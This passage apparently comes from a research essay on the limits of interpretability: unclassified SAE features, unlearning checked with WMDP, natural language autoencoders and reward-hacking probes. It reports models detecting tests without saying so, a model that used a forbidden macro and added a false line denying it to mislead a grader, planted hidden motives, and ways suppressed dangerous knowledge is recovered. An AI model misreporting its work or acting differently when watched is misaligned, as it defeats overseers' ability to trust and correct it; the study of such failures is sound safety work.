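where u is the probability that a feature for X, if there is one, would be unclassified. If X is no different from other features, u equals r. The chance then falls to 2.7 percent when r is 25 percent and to 5.3 percent when r is 50 percent. But the planted motive was missing from the dictionary because the SAE's training text contained so little about it, and the same could be true of many rare and dangerous things. If u is 90 percent, the search lowers the chance only from 10 to 9.1 percent.

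This feature had no latent to label, so better labels alone aren't enough to support the claim. Sampling the catch-all class can bound how common a known property is among the latents, but it wouldn't have found this feature either.

### Removing a capability

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model forget something specific, such as how to attack computer networks. Researchers often check the result with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten all the tested material should score about 25 percent by guessing.

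Some unlearned models score close to that on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 such models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking for a letter. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The neurons helped to explain the two main ways the knowledge stayed hidden. In some models, any text about cybersecurity disrupted the later calculations, much as a secret trigger would. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through and then lose its lead near the output. Training had made a group of neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, or hundreds of times with one method.

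Shone and Dunlap recovered suppressed answers in two experiments. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single direction from the activations, and the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In several models, they reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place.

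Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without looking inside the models. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88 percent of its original level.

Recovering knowledge from a model once refutes the claim that it was removed, while repeated failures to recover it only make removal more likely. The size of the catch-all class matters when someone tries to delete knowledge by switching off labeled features. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model lose the fact. If a fact depends on 100 neurons, switching off the labeled ones leaves 25 in place if a quarter are unclassified and 50 if half are. In the Gemma experiments, setting the biology latents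 to zero didn't remove the knowledge, as one would expect if other parts of the model also supplied it.

Hiding knowledge has some value while the developer controls the weights, but it offers little protection once people can download and retrain the model.

### Understanding the whole model

Most behaviors depend on several features at once. If an explanation needs k features and each has a label with probability 1 − r, the chance that all k have labels is (1 − r)ᵏ, again assuming independence.

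| Features in the explanation | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 13% |
| 5 | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.1% |

A taxonomy can cover three-quarters of a model's features and still fully explain almost none of its more complicated behaviors. Even with every feature labeled, a researcher would also need to know how the features interact.

Cammarata, who is more optimistic than most, calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Nearly every last-layer neuron in that network was easy to interpret, so his example suggests that it may be possible to understand a whole network, but it doesn't suggest that this is possible when a quarter of the network is unexplained.

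### Is the remainder only noise?

Unclassified features may matter less than others, though all these calculations assume they could matter just as much. The best evidence is that when Tigges and colleagues switched off a language model's weakest neuron activations, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that the model depends more on stronger activations, and that descriptions can predict those more precisely. If this held everywhere, the least understood activity in a model would also be the least important.

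A neuron without a label can fire strongly, so unclassified neurons are not the same as weak activations. A direct test of whether unclassified neurons are noise would switch them off and check whether the behaviors people care about change.

A small average rise in loss can also hide severe damage on a few tokens. If a model's average loss is 2, measured in natural logarithms, a 2.9 percent rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. If the entire rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 0.3 percent of its former probability. Nobody has shown that the damage is this concentrated.

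Whether something looks like noise also depends on the test text. Without a prompt that mentions 2027, the training behind the Israeli food behavior would seem to have no effect. Biologists who assumed unexplained genes were unimportant would have removed genes that the minimal cell needs to live. The noise theory may be right about most of the catch-all class in a given model, but a safety claim usually depends on the exceptions.

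### Tests that a model can recognize

A second reply is that nobody needs to understand the features if the model behaves well in enough tests. Behavioral tests do cover unclassified features, because they run the whole model, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested but didn't say so. They used a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary English. For each response, they had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens, and a grader looked for descriptions that treated the situation as a test. One such description was enough to count the transcript as showing awareness. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned that it might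 be in a test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives figures for two of the evaluations. The tool found signs of awareness 16 percent of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1 percent.

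The measure is sensitive to mistakes because one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript. A false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. In practice, the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss cases. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, its responses expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long.

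Two further experiments support using the measure to compare tests. Awareness rose when the researchers steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic, awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as the model's estimate of the odds that it is being tested.

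Newer models also write out less of their reasoning, which makes unspoken suspicion harder to catch by reading their output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

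A behavioral check can miss a model's intent. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line to the script saying it hadn't. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model meant this line to mislead whoever graded the work, but its output never mentioned a grader.

Good results on many tests put an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations that the model treats the same way as the tests. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.1 percent. That limit doesn't apply to real use if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently as a result.

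### Methods without a taxonomy

A third reply is that researchers can read a model's activations without sorting its features first. Probes do this for one question at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task by cheating, and probes can detect this signal in real time. The probes need no taxonomy, but somebody has to think of reward hacking and collect examples of it, so a set of probes has no class for dangers that nobody has anticipated. In this respect it resembles the detector built from neurons, and the same kind of test can establish how well it works.

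Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are more open-ended. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activation. Before this training, the researchers train both models on summaries written by another model, because otherwise the text tends to turn into nonsense.

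An NLA's descriptions don't require a list of classes and can be as specific as English allows. This helped in the audit of the planted motive. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading activations. Some of the descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, which the NLA's own training text hadn't mentioned. The NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited that model's knowledge.

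Even so, the auditors with an NLA missed the motive at least 85 percent of the time. If a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such a motive, and an auditor with a 15 percent success rate finds nothing, that estimate should fall only to 8.6 percent. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them.

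The NLAs in the study reproduced 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, so their text also leaves out 20 to 40 percent of it. A reader can at least count the unlabeled latents in a taxonomy, but a fluent description doesn't show where something is missing.

Some of what the text does contain is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's descriptions against the passage the model was reading and found that they regularly included invented details. The description of a passage on Korean historical records, for example, included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they covered general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Anyone can check these claims against the passage, but claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked in the same way.

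A language model may also be unable to put some of the information in a model into words, such as the trigger for a planted behavior. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, summarizes a July 2026 study which found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, on top of much more automatic processing. If NLAs mostly pick up what a model can report, their gaps would be in the automatic part. An SAE might have latents for some of that part, which is a good reason to use both tools.

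The compute NLAs need limits how much they can cover. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs little enough compute to run all the time. A developer could use probes to watch for known problems and save the NLA for transcripts that look suspicious, but would then miss problematic transcripts that don't look suspicious.

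### Two changes of aim and a dissent

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how, over the previous year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well, and it measures its progress by experiment.

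Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because people can learn less than before from a model's written reasoning, and partly because incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions need to be investigated.

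Monitoring requires detectors that work, and investigating an incident requires a claim about its cause. A detector can work, and a claim about a cause can hold, when half of the features are unclassified, so the new priorities make sense even for someone who expects the catch-all class to stay large. They aren't evidence that it must stay large, because a team that needs results within 18 months would have good reason to postpone a complete list whether or not one is possible.

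Cammarata thinks that the prospects for full understanding are far better than he had feared. He wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale, and to stop building dictionaries of hypothesized features. This would remove one obstacle to enumeration, because a model's neurons can all be listed, whereas an SAE can lack a latent for something important. If only 3 percent of the neurons were unexplained, a search that found no sign of X would lower the probability of X from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent, provided X was no more likely than anything else to be in the unexplained part.

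However, language models also have *attention heads*, components separate from neurons that move information from one word to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to users who seemed to mean harm, the refusal feature worked by changing what those heads attended to, so a complete catalog of neurons would have left out that step.
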